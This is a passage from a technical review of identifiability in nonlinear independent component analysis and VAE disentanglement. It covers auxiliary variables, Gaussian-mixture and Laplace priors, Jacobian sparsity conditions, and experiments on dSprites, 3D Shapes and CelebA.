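For Gaussian noise, Sipilä and colleagues proved recovery up to order, scale and a constant shift. They state that the theorem needs sufficient change in either the autoregressive coefficients or the noise variance. For sources with first-order dependence, no trend and noise variance 1, a short argument shows why changing coefficients are enough. Comparing two values of u gives a log-density ratio whose only terms involving the present are

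Σᵢ [ γᵢ(u) − γᵢ(u₀) ] sᵢ(t) sᵢ(t − 1).

With enough values of u, the data determine the products sᵢ(t) sᵢ(t − 1) up to linear combinations. If another model of the same data has latents zⱼ = hⱼ(s), each product sᵢ(t) sᵢ(t − 1) must be a linear combination of the products hⱼ(s(t)) hⱼ(s(t − 1)). Because the functions hⱼ are linearly independent, a combination of several of these products can't be written as one function of s(t) times one function of s(t − 1). Since sᵢ(t) sᵢ(t − 1) has that form, its combination contains only one term, and the corresponding latent zⱼ is a multiple of sᵢ.

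This argument also covers the case of constant noise variance. The published matrix condition, read literally, excludes this case because it requires the coefficient of z(t)² to vary, and that coefficient is constant when the noise variance is constant.

The simulations used six sources and six observed variables at 100 locations and 500 time points, with 500 trials per setting. A changing trend made recovery worse for every method. When only the autoregressive coefficients changed, the new method was the only one that recovered the sources from nonlinear mixtures. In that setting, assuming too few past time steps hurt recovery considerably, while assuming too many did little harm.

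Sipilä and colleagues also forecast 24 days of weather and air pollution at 58 stations in Athens. The better version of their method had a weighted squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.56 for the best conventional competitor and 0.63 for the earlier iVAE. A thoroughly mixed representation can also predict well, so good forecasts do not prove that the latents are the true sources.

The encoding of u made a large difference. Describing time and place by smooth functions worked better than using separate segments, which gave an error of 0.84, the worst of all. Identifiability on the observed values of u does not guarantee good predictions at new ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies when the learnt structure extends to new values.

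### Where suitable side information exists

Time is often the easiest choice for u, since it comes with every recording. Hyvärinen and Morioka mention brain recordings, natural video and financial series as data whose variances change. At a cocktail party, the segments could be stretches in which different people speak more loudly. Other choices include the subject in a medical study, the stimulus in a brain experiment, and the sound that accompanies an image.

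A second measurement of the same sources can also serve as u. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second view with its own nonlinear mixing and some random disturbance. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025), some of the sources are observable and serve as side information for the rest. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives each source its own auxiliary variable, which must contain all the available information for predicting that source.

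Many convenient choices of u break the assumption that the sources are independent given u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn against computing u from x. For example, if u were s₁ + s₂, fixing u would make each source determine the other. Labels from clustering the images have a similar problem, because each cluster selects certain combinations of sources. Class labels can also fail, because age affects both size and coat colour among dogs of one breed. The review by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes an extension that allows dependent sources, as long as u does not change the dependence.

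The mixing function must also stay the same when u changes, because otherwise the volume terms no longer cancel in the log-density ratios. Using the hospital as u for medical images is therefore risky if each hospital has a different scanner. At the party, the speakers and microphones must not move between segments.

A classifier trained to predict u from x can help check the conditions when the noise is small. Its log-odds for each value of u against u₀, computed at every observation, form a matrix with one row per value of u, and each row is centred by subtracting its mean. By the ratio formula, the matrix of exact log-odds has rank nk if the sources follow the iVAE's model and u changes them in enough ways. A lower rank means u does not change the sources enough for the theorem to apply. A higher rank contradicts the assumed number of sources or statistics, the conditional independence,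 or the fixed mixing function.

This check needs more than nk + 1 values of u to detect a rank that is too high. With finite data, estimation error also makes some of the matrix's singular values small when they should be zero, so the rank is a matter of judgement. The theorems assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they do not establish how many samples are enough.

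## Identifiability from source shape or decoder structure alone

The iVAE needs a label or time index for every observation. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) proved that a model can be identifiable without observed labels if its decoder belongs to a restricted class. In their model, a hidden label u selects one of several Gaussians, and the source vector s is drawn from it, so the sources follow a Gaussian mixture. Even the number of Gaussians can be unknown. The decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it divides source space into regions and has the form As + b in each. ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, a) for an input a, compute such functions.

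### Gaussian mixtures and piecewise affine decoders

How much the data determine depends on two further conditions, one on the decoder and one on the sources.

| Decoder | Sources | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly injective | Any Gaussian mixture | Source distribution, up to an affine map |
| Weakly injective | Mixture with distinct variance ratios | Source distribution, up to order, scale and shift |
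| Continuous and injective | Any Gaussian mixture | Source distribution and decoder, up to an affine map |
| Continuous and injective | Mixture with distinct variance ratios | Source distribution and decoder, up to order, scale and shift |

A decoder is weakly injective if every observation in some small ball comes from exactly one source vector and the set of observations that come from infinitely many source vectors has measure zero. "Distinct variance ratios" means that the sources are independent given u and that, for some pair of labels, the ratio of a source's variances under the two labels is different for every source. Only the last row of the table is source separation, because knowing the sources' distribution is not enough to determine which source values produced a given observation.

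The proof of the affine results uses the fact that Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so their values in any small region determine them everywhere. If two models fit the data, there is a small region of data space in which both decoders are invertible and affine. There, each model gives the data as an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. The two transformed mixtures agree in this region and therefore everywhere, so an affine map must carry one model's source distribution to the other's. To identify the decoder, Kivva and colleagues show that a continuous piecewise affine map that preserves a Gaussian mixture could change from one region to the next only by a reflection. Such a change would fold the space, which an injective decoder cannot do.

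The variance ratios then remove the affine ambiguity. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the diagonal covariance matrices of the sources under two labels. An affine map with matrix A turns them into AΣ₁Aᵀ and AΣ₂Aᵀ, and

(AΣ₂Aᵀ)(AΣ₁Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ A⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variance ratios, and its eigenvectors are the columns of A. If the ratios all differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to length, so the data determine the columns of A up to order and scale.

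Two labels are enough for any number of sources. In the earlier example with an unrestricted decoder and known labels, variances of (1, 1) and (2, 4) still allowed a nonlinear scrambling along ellipses. That scrambling is not piecewise affine, so the same variances are sufficient here even with hidden labels. If the model also requires the sources to be independent in the pooled data, no condition on the variance ratios is needed. Once only an affine map is left, the sources can be separated by Comon's theorem, provided that at most one source is Gaussian.

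A decoder that folds the source space can violate weak injectivity. With the decoder |s|, an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians centred at −2, −1 and 3 produces the same data as one centred at −2, 1 and 3, if all the components have the same variance. No affine map turns one mixture into the other.

Kivva and colleagues simulated 50 small models with two or three mixture components and computed the likelihood by numerical integration. The true parameters were the unique optimum every time. They also trained a VAE with several mixture priors ten times on images of handwritten digits. The MCC between runs was about 0.7, and rose to between 0.91 and 0.94 when the comparison allowed for a linear realignment of the latents. This agreement supports the affine result but is not evidence that the latents are true sources. Kivva and colleagues stress that their theorems concern the likelihood,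 not the ELBO.

### Sources with a kink and a smooth decoder

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, reverse the roles. Their decoder is smooth, and the irregularity is in the source density. The mixing function and its inverse must be real-analytic. All sources share a known density ρ with these properties:

- log ρ consists of finitely many analytic pieces, with at least one breakpoint inside the source's range.
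- The slope of log ρ jumps at every breakpoint.
- If the number of breakpoints is odd, the two pieces that meet at the middle one extend analytically past it. If it is even, the pieces on either side of the central interval extend analytically across it.

The main example is the Laplace density ½ exp(−|s|), whose logarithm has slope 1 below zero and −1 above. Densities proportional to exp(−|s|^α) with α between 0 and 1 fail the last condition because their slope is infinite at zero.

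Manring and Huang proved that, under these conditions, any two models that fit the data agree up to reordering, sign flips and shifts of the sources. The observed variables may outnumber the sources, and the noise must satisfy the same condition as in the iVAE theorem.

The proof is short for two Laplace sources. The map h from the true sources to the recovered ones is analytic and preserves their joint distribution. The change-of-variables formula therefore gives

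|h₁(s)| + |h₂(s)| − |s₁| − |s₂| = log |det J_h(s)|,

where J_h is the Jacobian of h.

1. The right side is analytic, so the left side cannot have a crease anywhere. But |s₁| has a crease along the line s₁ = 0, and only |h₁| or |h₂| can cancel it. They have creases only where h₁ or h₂ is zero, so one of the two must be zero on a stretch of the line, and by analyticity on the whole line. The same holds for the line s₂ = 0.
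2. If h₁ and h₂ were both zero on the same line, their gradients would be parallel there. If one of them were zero on both lines, its gradient would vanish where the lines cross. Either would make J_h singular, so each line belongs to a different latent.
3. Suppose h₁ is zero on the line s₁ = 0. Then h₁ = r(s) · s₁ for an analytic function r that is nonzero near the line. Away from the crossing point, (|r| − 1)|s₁| is the only part of the left side that could have a crease. It equals (|r| − 1)s₁ on one side of the line and −(|r| − 1)s₁ on the other. One power series can match both only if |r| = 1, so h₁ is s₁ or −s₁.

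The same argument applies to h₂. For other densities, Manring and Huang reach the last step by comparing power-series coefficients. If ρ has several kinks, h must map kinks to kinks, either preserving or reversing their order.

The rotated-Gaussian counterexample fails here because the function that converts a Laplace variable to a Gaussian one is not analytic, since its second derivative is discontinuous at zero.

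If the true sources do not follow ρ but are analytic distortions of variables that do, the model recovers them only up to elementwise transformations, as with any fixed prior.

### Experiments with Laplace sources

Manring and Huang tested the theorem with normalising flows on two kinds of synthetic mixture. One applied a separate smooth distortion to each output of a random linear mixture, and the other used a three-layer network with the smooth softplus activation, log(1 + eˣ). To make training easier, they reduced the spread of the mixing matrices' singular values. The table shows the average MCC over five datasets with ten Laplace sources.

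| Activation function in the flow | Analytic? | Distorted linear mixture | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Softplus | Yes | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Leaky hard tanh | No | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Leaky ReLU | No | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The ranking fits the theorem, but non-identifiability is probably not the only cause of the low scores. In the next experiment, flows with Gaussian sources, which are not identifiable, scored above 0.4. The leaky ReLU flows scored much lower, which suggests that they also fitted the data poorly.

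The second experiment used tanh throughout and varied the source distribution. These are the results for 25 sources.

| Source distribution | Meets the theorem's conditions? | Distorted linear mixture | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Yes | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mixture of two Laplaces | Yes | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian | No | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gamma | No | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Triangular | Yes | 0.39 | 0.40 |
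| Laplace cut off at ±2 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The last two rows contradict what one would expect from the theorem. Manring and Huang had predicted these failures because both distributions have compact support, meaning the sources stay within a closed, bounded interval. On such a set, analytic functions can approximate any smooth function as closely as desired, including one that scrambles the sources, so a false solution can fit almost perfectly.

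This explanation seems incomplete. About 99.995% of a standard Laplace distribution lies between −10 and 10, so a scrambling function that works on that interval would also fit Laplace data almost perfectly. The flows for the bounded sources also had an extra tanh at the output, so the experiments differed in more than the support. It is still unclear why Laplace sources are so much easier to recover in practice.

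Manring and Huang trained ten flows with different random seeds on the daily returns of 15 companies' shares from 1999 to 2026. The results were more reproducible with a Laplace prior (average MCC between runs of 0.87) than with a Gaussian one (0.52). A flow with leaky ReLU activations and mixture priors, chosen to match the model of Kivva and colleagues, reached only 0.48. Share returns have no known sources, so the experiment does not test recovery.

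They also trained a VAE on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. It had 128 latents, smooth activation functions, and Laplace distributions for both the prior and the encoder. Several latents appeared to control one attribute each, such as head orientation, bangs, skin colour or a smile. This evidence is purely visual, and the training loss combined the ELBO with a term that compares images at several scales.

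Manring and Huang leave open how the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood affects their result. The gap still favors orthogonal decoders under a Laplace prior, so it could move the optimum away from the true mixing when that mixing is far from orthogonal.

### Why a standard Gaussian prior satisfies neither result

The affine results of Kivva and colleagues cover a standard Gaussian, which is a mixture with one component, but the condition on variance ratios needs at least two components. The only affine maps that preserve a standard Gaussian are rotations and reflections, so a continuous, injective ReLU decoder is identifiable up to a rotation or reflection of the latents. Kivva and colleagues therefore count the ordinary VAE as an identifiable special case. The result excludes nonlinear scrambling but leaves the rotation problem of factor analysis unsolved.

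A Gaussian density also has no kink, so the theorem of Manring and Huang does not apply. An analytic decoder still allows even nonlinear scrambling, because a rotation whose angle varies with distance from the origin can be analytic.

With a ReLU decoder, the ELBO might remove the remaining rotational ambiguity. Suppose the true mixing is piecewise affine with orthogonal Jacobian columns, and in at least one region the columns all have different lengths. Every other model in the class that fits the data rotates or reflects the sources, and in that region only reorderings and sign flips keep the columns orthogonal. A low-noise VAE should then favour the true sources. This is not yet a theorem, because the low-noise result of Reizinger and colleagues assumes a decoder with continuous second derivatives, while the slope of a ReLU decoder jumps between regions.

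### Zeros in the Jacobian

The sources can have any smooth density if each one affects only some of the observed variables in a suitable pattern. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, call their condition structural sparsity. Let Fᵢ be the set of sources that affect observed variable i for at least some source values. For every source k, there must be a set Cₖ of observed variables such that

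⋂_{i ∈ Cₖ} Fᵢ = {k}.

In other words, k is the only source that affects every variable in Cₖ. With letters for nonzero entries, the Jacobian pattern

[[a, b, 0], [0, c, e], [g, 0, h]]

meets the condition. The variables x₁ and x₃ have only source 1 in common, x₁ and x₂ only source 2, and x₂ and x₃ only source 3. The shear has the pattern [[a, b], [0, c]] and breaks the condition, because source 1 affects only x₁, which source 2 also affects. With two sources and two observed variables, the condition in fact allows no mixing at all.

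Zheng and colleagues proved recovery up to order and elementwise functions under three further assumptions:

- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The learnt Jacobian has no more nonzero positions than the true one.
- The true Jacobian J varies enough. If Fᵢ contains m sources, there are m points at which the i-th rows of J together span every direction that Fᵢ allows. The learnt Jacobian can be written as J(s)T(s), and some constant matrix with the same zero pattern as T must map these rows into the zero pattern of the learnt row i.

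The idea is that a model whose latents mix the true sources usually has nonzero Jacobian entries where the true model has zeros, so the sparsest model that fits the data is the true one. The last assumption excludes linear mixtures, because their Jacobian is constant. Zheng and colleagues give a separate identifiability result for linear mixtures, which can hold even when the sources are Gaussian.

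Changing the units of an observed variable leaves every zero in place, so structural sparsity, unlike orthogonality, does not depend on units. Rotating the observations preserves orthogonality but generally removes the zeros.

The ELBO does not reward zeros in the decoder's Jacobian, so training an ordinary VAE does not favour the sparsest decoder. Zheng and colleagues found that flows trained with a sparsity penalty recovered the sources better than unpenalised flows. However, they penalised the absolute values of the entries in the *unmixing* function's Jacobian, whereas the theorem concerns the number of nonzero entries in the mixing function's Jacobian. These measures can differ greatly. For example, the matrix [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]] satisfies structural sparsity, but its inverse has no zeros. The experiment therefore supports sparsity penalties in general more than it supports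 this theorem.

In drawings of triangles, the penalised flow found four latents that looked like rotation, width, height and grey level. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the condition may hold in practice. That is doubtful for this dataset, because any pixel that a triangle's edge can cross depends on all four properties.

If the observed variables outnumber the sources, the 2022 paper rules out only the rotated-Gaussian solutions. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves full identifiability for this case under a weaker sparsity condition.

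*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) builds sparsity into a VAE. Its theorem requires at least two *anchor features* for each source, which are observed variables that depend on that source alone. Nobody has to know in advance which variables they are. For two sources, the Jacobian pattern

[[a, 0], [b, 0], [0, c], [0, e], [g, h]]

meets the condition, and deleting any of the first four rows breaks it. At a cocktail party, each speaker would need two microphones that pick up nobody else. Without noise, two anchors of the same source are functions of each other, which gives the data a recognisable pattern. The three-source example above has no anchors, so structural sparsity can hold without them. The model, called the sparse VAE, has a prior that favours sparse connections between latents and observed variables, so its training differs from that of an ordinary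 VAE.

### Diverse influences without zeros

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, allow every source to affect every observed variable. They treat each row of the Jacobian as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of sources, and require these points to be widely scattered. At each s, there must be positive weights w₁, …, w_d such that all the rows lie in the set

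B = { y : Σₖ |yₖ|/wₖ ≤ 1 },

which for two sources is a diamond with corners at ±w₁ and ±w₂ on the axes. Let E be the largest-volume ellipsoid inside B, and let H be the convex hull of the rows, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The condition, called *sufficiently diverse influence*, has two parts:

- H contains E.
- The only hyperplanes that touch both E and H from outside are those that contain the faces of B.

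With two sources and w₁ = w₂ = 1, E is a circle of radius 0.71. A Jacobian with the eight rows (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) meets the condition even though none of its entries is zero. A Jacobian with the rows (±0.7, ±0.3) and (±0.3, ±0.7) fails it because the convex hull of these rows does not contain the circle, and no other choice of w₁ and w₂ satisfies the condition.

The condition requires at least 2d observed variables. Each source must also raise some variables and lower others, so the anchor pattern above fails if all its nonzero entries are positive. Like orthogonality, the condition depends on units, and doubling one observed variable in the eight-row example violates it.

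Nguyen and Fu proved that the sources are then recoverable up to acceptable ambiguities, even if they are statistically dependent. Their method trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the data exactly while maximising the average of log det(JᵀJ), where J is the decoder's Jacobian, and limiting the sum of absolute values in each row of J. Maximising this term spreads the rows out. The low-noise ELBO lacks this term and instead penalises long Jacobian columns, so the guarantee does not carry over to an ordinary VAE.

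### A VAE with learnt mixture priors

*PDGMM-VAE* (Wei and Sun, 2026) gives each latent its own Gaussian-mixture prior and learns the priors together with the encoder and decoder. In a test with three sources and two layers of tanh mixing, the correlations between true and recovered sources were 0.994, 0.969 and 0.959.

Wei and Sun state that their method has no guarantee for nonlinear mixtures. They prove only a weak result for linear mixtures with little noise, where priors that differ between latents can also determine the order of the sources. The theorems of Kivva and colleagues do not cover the nonlinear test because tanh mixing is not piecewise affine, and the theorem of Manring and Huang does not cover it because Gaussian mixture densities have no kinks. The rotated-Gaussian counterexample fully applies to smooth sources with a flexible smooth decoder, so the priors alone cannot explain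 the good result. The mixing may have been mild enough for linear ICA to do nearly as well, which a direct comparison could test.

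## What trained VAEs recover in experiments on images

The low-noise theorem does not cover images, which have far more pixels than latents. Experiments are needed to show whether the ELBO still favours orthogonal Jacobian columns for images and whether this helps the VAE recover the true sources.

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017 and reported that a weight above 1 on the KL term made individual latents correspond more closely to individual properties of an image. Most later tests use two synthetic datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes. Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, and the factors that vary are shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3D Shapes images show an object in a coloured room. A program renders every combination of the factors in each dataset, so the factors are independent and researchers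 know their values.

Locatello and colleagues included the β-VAE and its main successors among their 12,000 models. Random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. Duan and colleagues later reused 3,600 of these models. These covered six methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes, with six hyperparameter settings per method and 50 seeds per setting. β-VAEs with β = 1 scored low, and more runs scored well as β rose, in line with the 2017 result.

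The large study refuted the hope that a better penalty would make disentanglement reliable, but its results are consistent with the idea that diagonal posteriors favour particular axes. If the objective has several competing optima, and only some align with the true factors, training from different seeds will reach different optima and the scores will vary widely.

### What the scores measure

Image studies rarely use the MCC, partly because a factor such as shape has no numerical order. A common alternative is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor wᵢ, it compares the two latents that carry the most information about that factor:

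MIG = average over i of [ I(wᵢ; z₍₁₎) − I(wᵢ; z₍₂₎) ] / H(wᵢ).

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative latents for wᵢ. The score is 1 if each factor has one latent that determines it and no other latent that carries information about it. If a model rotates two identically distributed, symmetric factors by 45 degrees, both latents are equally informative about each factor and the MIG is 0, although the MCC is about 0.71. The MIG can fail to penalize a latent that encodes two factors, because both factors get the full score if no other latent encodes them.

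The DCI disentanglement score measures whether each latent helps to predict only one factor. The SAP score resembles the mutual information gap (MIG) but uses prediction accuracy instead of mutual information. For the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, researchers hold one factor fixed, vary the rest, and test whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the latents. The β-VAE score's classifier can combine several latents, so representations that mix factors can score well.

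Different disentanglement scores often rank the same models differently. When Duan and colleagues ranked models by four of these scores, the rank correlation between two scores averaged 0.67. In one case a β-TC-VAE and a β-VAE had FactorVAE scores of 0.77 and 0.75, although the β-TC-VAE's latents were visibly more mixed. Each score is also computed against a single list of factors treated as correct, so a model that describes colour by hue and saturation scores lower if the list uses red, green and blue.

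### Altering the images slightly

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether VAEs succeed on these datasets because the true factors happen to line up with the directions a VAE prefers. They altered the images so that the factors stayed the same but the preferred directions moved:

1. They trained β-VAEs from several random starts and kept the most and the least disentangled model.
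2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from its true factors. The pattern made the latents of the worse model more useful for reconstruction and those of the better model less useful.
3. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Such small changes can still alter the Jacobian substantially. For example, adding 0.1 sin(50s) to a pixel changes its value by at most 0.1 but its derivative with respect to s by up to 5.

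As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG on 3D Shapes over ten seeds.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

An ordinary autoencoder, whose training objective does not favor any particular axes, scored 0.06 on the original images. The β-VAE therefore lost almost all of its advantage, and the noise column shows that the size of the change did not cause this loss.

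PCL (permutation-contrastive learning), which is not a VAE, learns from the order of images in time. Its steady score indicates that the factors were still recoverable from the altered images. SlowVAE also uses temporal information, through a prior under which latents change sparsely over time. Although its model is provably identifiable, its score fell, perhaps because of the gap left by a diagonal posterior.

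The dSprites results are less clear. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored lower with noise (0.16) than with the designed pattern (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

Retuning the hyperparameters on the altered 3D Shapes images did not restore the original performance. Very strong regularisation partly restored it, but only in models left with too few active latents, and Zietlow and colleagues excluded those runs.

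This experiment is good evidence that VAEs depend on fine local structure in the data. It is weaker evidence that they depend on orthogonality in particular, because the patterns targeted reconstruction error and not the angles between Jacobian columns. The patterns also had to be designed against a trained β-VAE, so the experiment does not show how often real data have such unhelpful structure.

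### Four chosen factors

Reizinger and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose images they expected to satisfy IMA. They trained an ordinary VAE on Sprites, a set of rendered images of simple objects, with four varying factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They left out shape because it is discrete, and rotation because some shapes are symmetric. A square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, so its image does not determine the angle.

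In the best of ten runs, the correlations between true and recovered factors were 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for both vertical position and colour, and 0.933 for size. During training, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tended to rise as the decoder's independent mechanism analysis (IMA) contrast fell. The decoder's noise variance was 1, so the result did not require an extremely small variance.

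These are the strongest recovery figures for an unmodified VAE on images in this group of experiments, but the conditions were favourable. Reizinger and colleagues used a Beta prior that matched the true distribution of the factors, and the correlations come from the best run, not an average. The contrast fell as the MCC rose, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, since both could improve because the model was learning the images.

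Simple rendered images can satisfy orthogonality almost by construction. For example, moving a bright disc to the right on a dark background brightens pixels on its right edge and darkens pixels on its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both edges. The two edges' contributions to the dot product cancel, so the Jacobian columns for position and size are orthogonal. Brightness and size are only roughly orthogonal, because changing brightness affects the whole disc and changing size affects only its rim. For a smoothly rendered disc with a radius of r pixels, the cosine of the angle between these two columns is about 1/√(2r), which gives an angle of about 77 degrees at a radius of ten pixels.

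If an ellipse is twice as long as it is wide and tilted at 45 degrees, horizontal and vertical shifts both change mainly the pixels along its two long edges. The two position columns are then about 29 degrees away from perpendicular. dSprites contains ellipses at many angles, so leaving out shape and rotation probably removed some violations of IMA as well as the problems that Reizinger and colleagues name. This somewhat supports their suspicion that the data in the study by Locatello and colleagues did not satisfy IMA.

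### Replacing the diagonal posterior

If diagonal posteriors cause the alignment, a VAE with a more flexible posterior should lose it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reports the most direct test of this prediction on images. The researchers trained a standard β-VAE and a version that replaced the diagonal Gaussian posterior with a normalising flow, keeping the rest of the architecture, the prior and the training procedure the same. A flow can represent correlations between latents, so it can fit the posterior of a decoder whose Jacobian columns are not orthogonal.

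The table gives the average scores over ten seeds, with their spread.

| Score | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow | 3D Shapes, diagonal | 3D Shapes, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| SAP | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| β-VAE score | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
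| FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |

Models with a diagonal posterior do better in all ten comparisons, but the five scores on each dataset describe the same models, so the comparisons are not all independent. The difference in FactorVAE score on dSprites is only half the spread between seeds, while the difference in DCI score on 3D Shapes is large.

On 3D Shapes, DCI ranged from poor to good across runs with a diagonal posterior, but was poor and nearly the same in every run with a flow. This suggests that a diagonal posterior allows training to find the true axes but does not guarantee that it will.

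Absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up. The β-VAE in this study had a MIG of 0.23 on 3D Shapes, compared with 0.60 in experiments by Zietlow and colleagues, who used exactly as many latents as factors and tuned some settings. That difference is larger than the effect of replacing the posterior, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

The experiment changes more than the posterior's ability to represent correlations. A flow is harder to train and can produce posteriors with several peaks. Its mean is also harder to obtain than a diagonal Gaussian's, so the scores may depend on which values researchers take as the latents. The five scores don't measure whether the decoder's Jacobian columns became less orthogonal, and the theory links the posterior to disentanglement through that orthogonality.

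Allen trained VAEs with ten latents on dSprites and compared a diagonal Gaussian posterior with a full-covariance Gaussian, averaging over five runs. Allen measured orthogonality using, in effect, the average absolute cosine between the decoder's Jacobian columns.

With diagonal posteriors, disentanglement and the orthogonality of the decoder Jacobian's columns tended to increase with β. With full posteriors, Allen found no clear trend, and the columns were further from orthogonal. In Allen's identity for the posterior covariance, the Jacobian term became diagonal more clearly than the second-derivative term did. The results therefore support orthogonal columns more strongly than they support Allen's second condition, that each column's length depends only on its own latent.

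Allen found that the columns were less orthogonal at β = 0.001 than at β = 1, the opposite of the trend the low-noise theorem would suggest. A follow-up experiment suggests that training is at least part of the reason. When Allen lowered β gradually from 1 to 0.001, the model kept good disentanglement and also produced sharp reconstructions. Training at β = 0.001 throughout gave sharp reconstructions but poor disentanglement. Both models ended with the same objective, so the difference came from how they were trained. At β = 0.001 the squared error counts a thousand times as much, relative to the KL term, as at β = 1, so a penalty of a few nats may have little influence early in training.

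### Rival explanations

A popular alternative attributes disentanglement to the factorised prior. Averaged over the data, the KL term of the ELBO splits into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ),

where q(z) is the distribution of the encoder's latents over the whole dataset. The middle part, called the *total correlation*, is zero when the latents are independent. FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE penalise it more strongly than an ordinary VAE does.

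Total correlation alone cannot select the true sources, because the rotated-Gaussian solutions also have independent latents. The experiments with flow and full-covariance posteriors also suggest that independence is not enough, since disentanglement worsened even though both kept the factorised prior. Independence may still help when the posterior is diagonal. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, FactorVAE had average DCI scores of 0.25 on dSprites and 0.68 on 3D Shapes, and β-TC-VAE had 0.30 and 0.65, all higher than the β-VAE's scores.

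The methods ranked similarly on the same paper's synthetic mixtures of six independent sources. The average MCC was 0.71 for the unpenalised flows, 0.82 for a VAE, 0.89 for a β-TC-VAE and 0.96 for the flows with the IMA penalty. The VAE did better than exact maximum likelihood, as the theory predicts, but its recovery was far from perfect even though the mixing satisfied IMA.

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, emphasise encoder noise and the shape of the prior. Noise makes the encodings of different images overlap, so nearby latents have to decode to similar images. Smooth, simple representations therefore score higher on the ELBO. In their account, β mainly controls the amount of overlap, and too little or too much is harmful.

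Mathieu and colleagues also proved that rotating the latents does not change the β-VAE objective if the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder can have any covariance matrix. A rotation R turns a covariance matrix S into RSRᵀ, which is generally not diagonal even if S is. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the usual encoder, whose covariance is diagonal, and they acknowledge that this restriction can favour some axes.

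Mathieu and colleagues found that increasing β did not improve the FactorVAE score on dSprites with a standard Gaussian prior, which conflicts with the results of Duan and colleagues and of Allen. Other priors improved the score, including Gaussians with a different variance for each latent and heavy-tailed Student-t distributions. Mathieu and colleagues trained 100 networks to estimate the average scores, and still found very large variation between networks.

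The improvement from unequal Gaussian variances probably comes from how training proceeds rather than from the objective. Rescaling each latent turns a prior with unequal variances into a standard Gaussian, and the encoder and decoder can compensate for the rescaling without changing the reconstruction or KL term. The best attainable objective is therefore the same for both priors if the encoder can give each latent its own variance.

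Rotating independent Student-t variables makes them dependent, so a Student-t prior could help determine the rotation when a diagonal posterior does not, as with a linear decoder whose columns have equal length. The explanations based on the prior and the posterior are compatible, and varying both in one experiment would test them directly.

The inductive biases of convolutional networks might also contribute. They cannot explain why results differed between posteriors, because the compared models used the same kind of decoder. They may still be necessary, since nobody has shown that a diagonal posterior would have the same effect on images if the model had a very different architecture.

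### Natural images

Photographs have no known true factors, so experiments on them can test the proposed mechanism but not whether a VAE recovers the factors. Allen repeated the comparison of diagonal and full posteriors on the CelebA photographs. With diagonal posteriors, the decoder relied on a limited set of latents, and the Jacobian columns for those latents were closer to orthogonal. With full posteriors, influence on the image declined smoothly from one latent to the next, and Allen found no comparable structure in the Jacobian. Reconstructions were about equally good, so reconstruction quality does not explain the difference.

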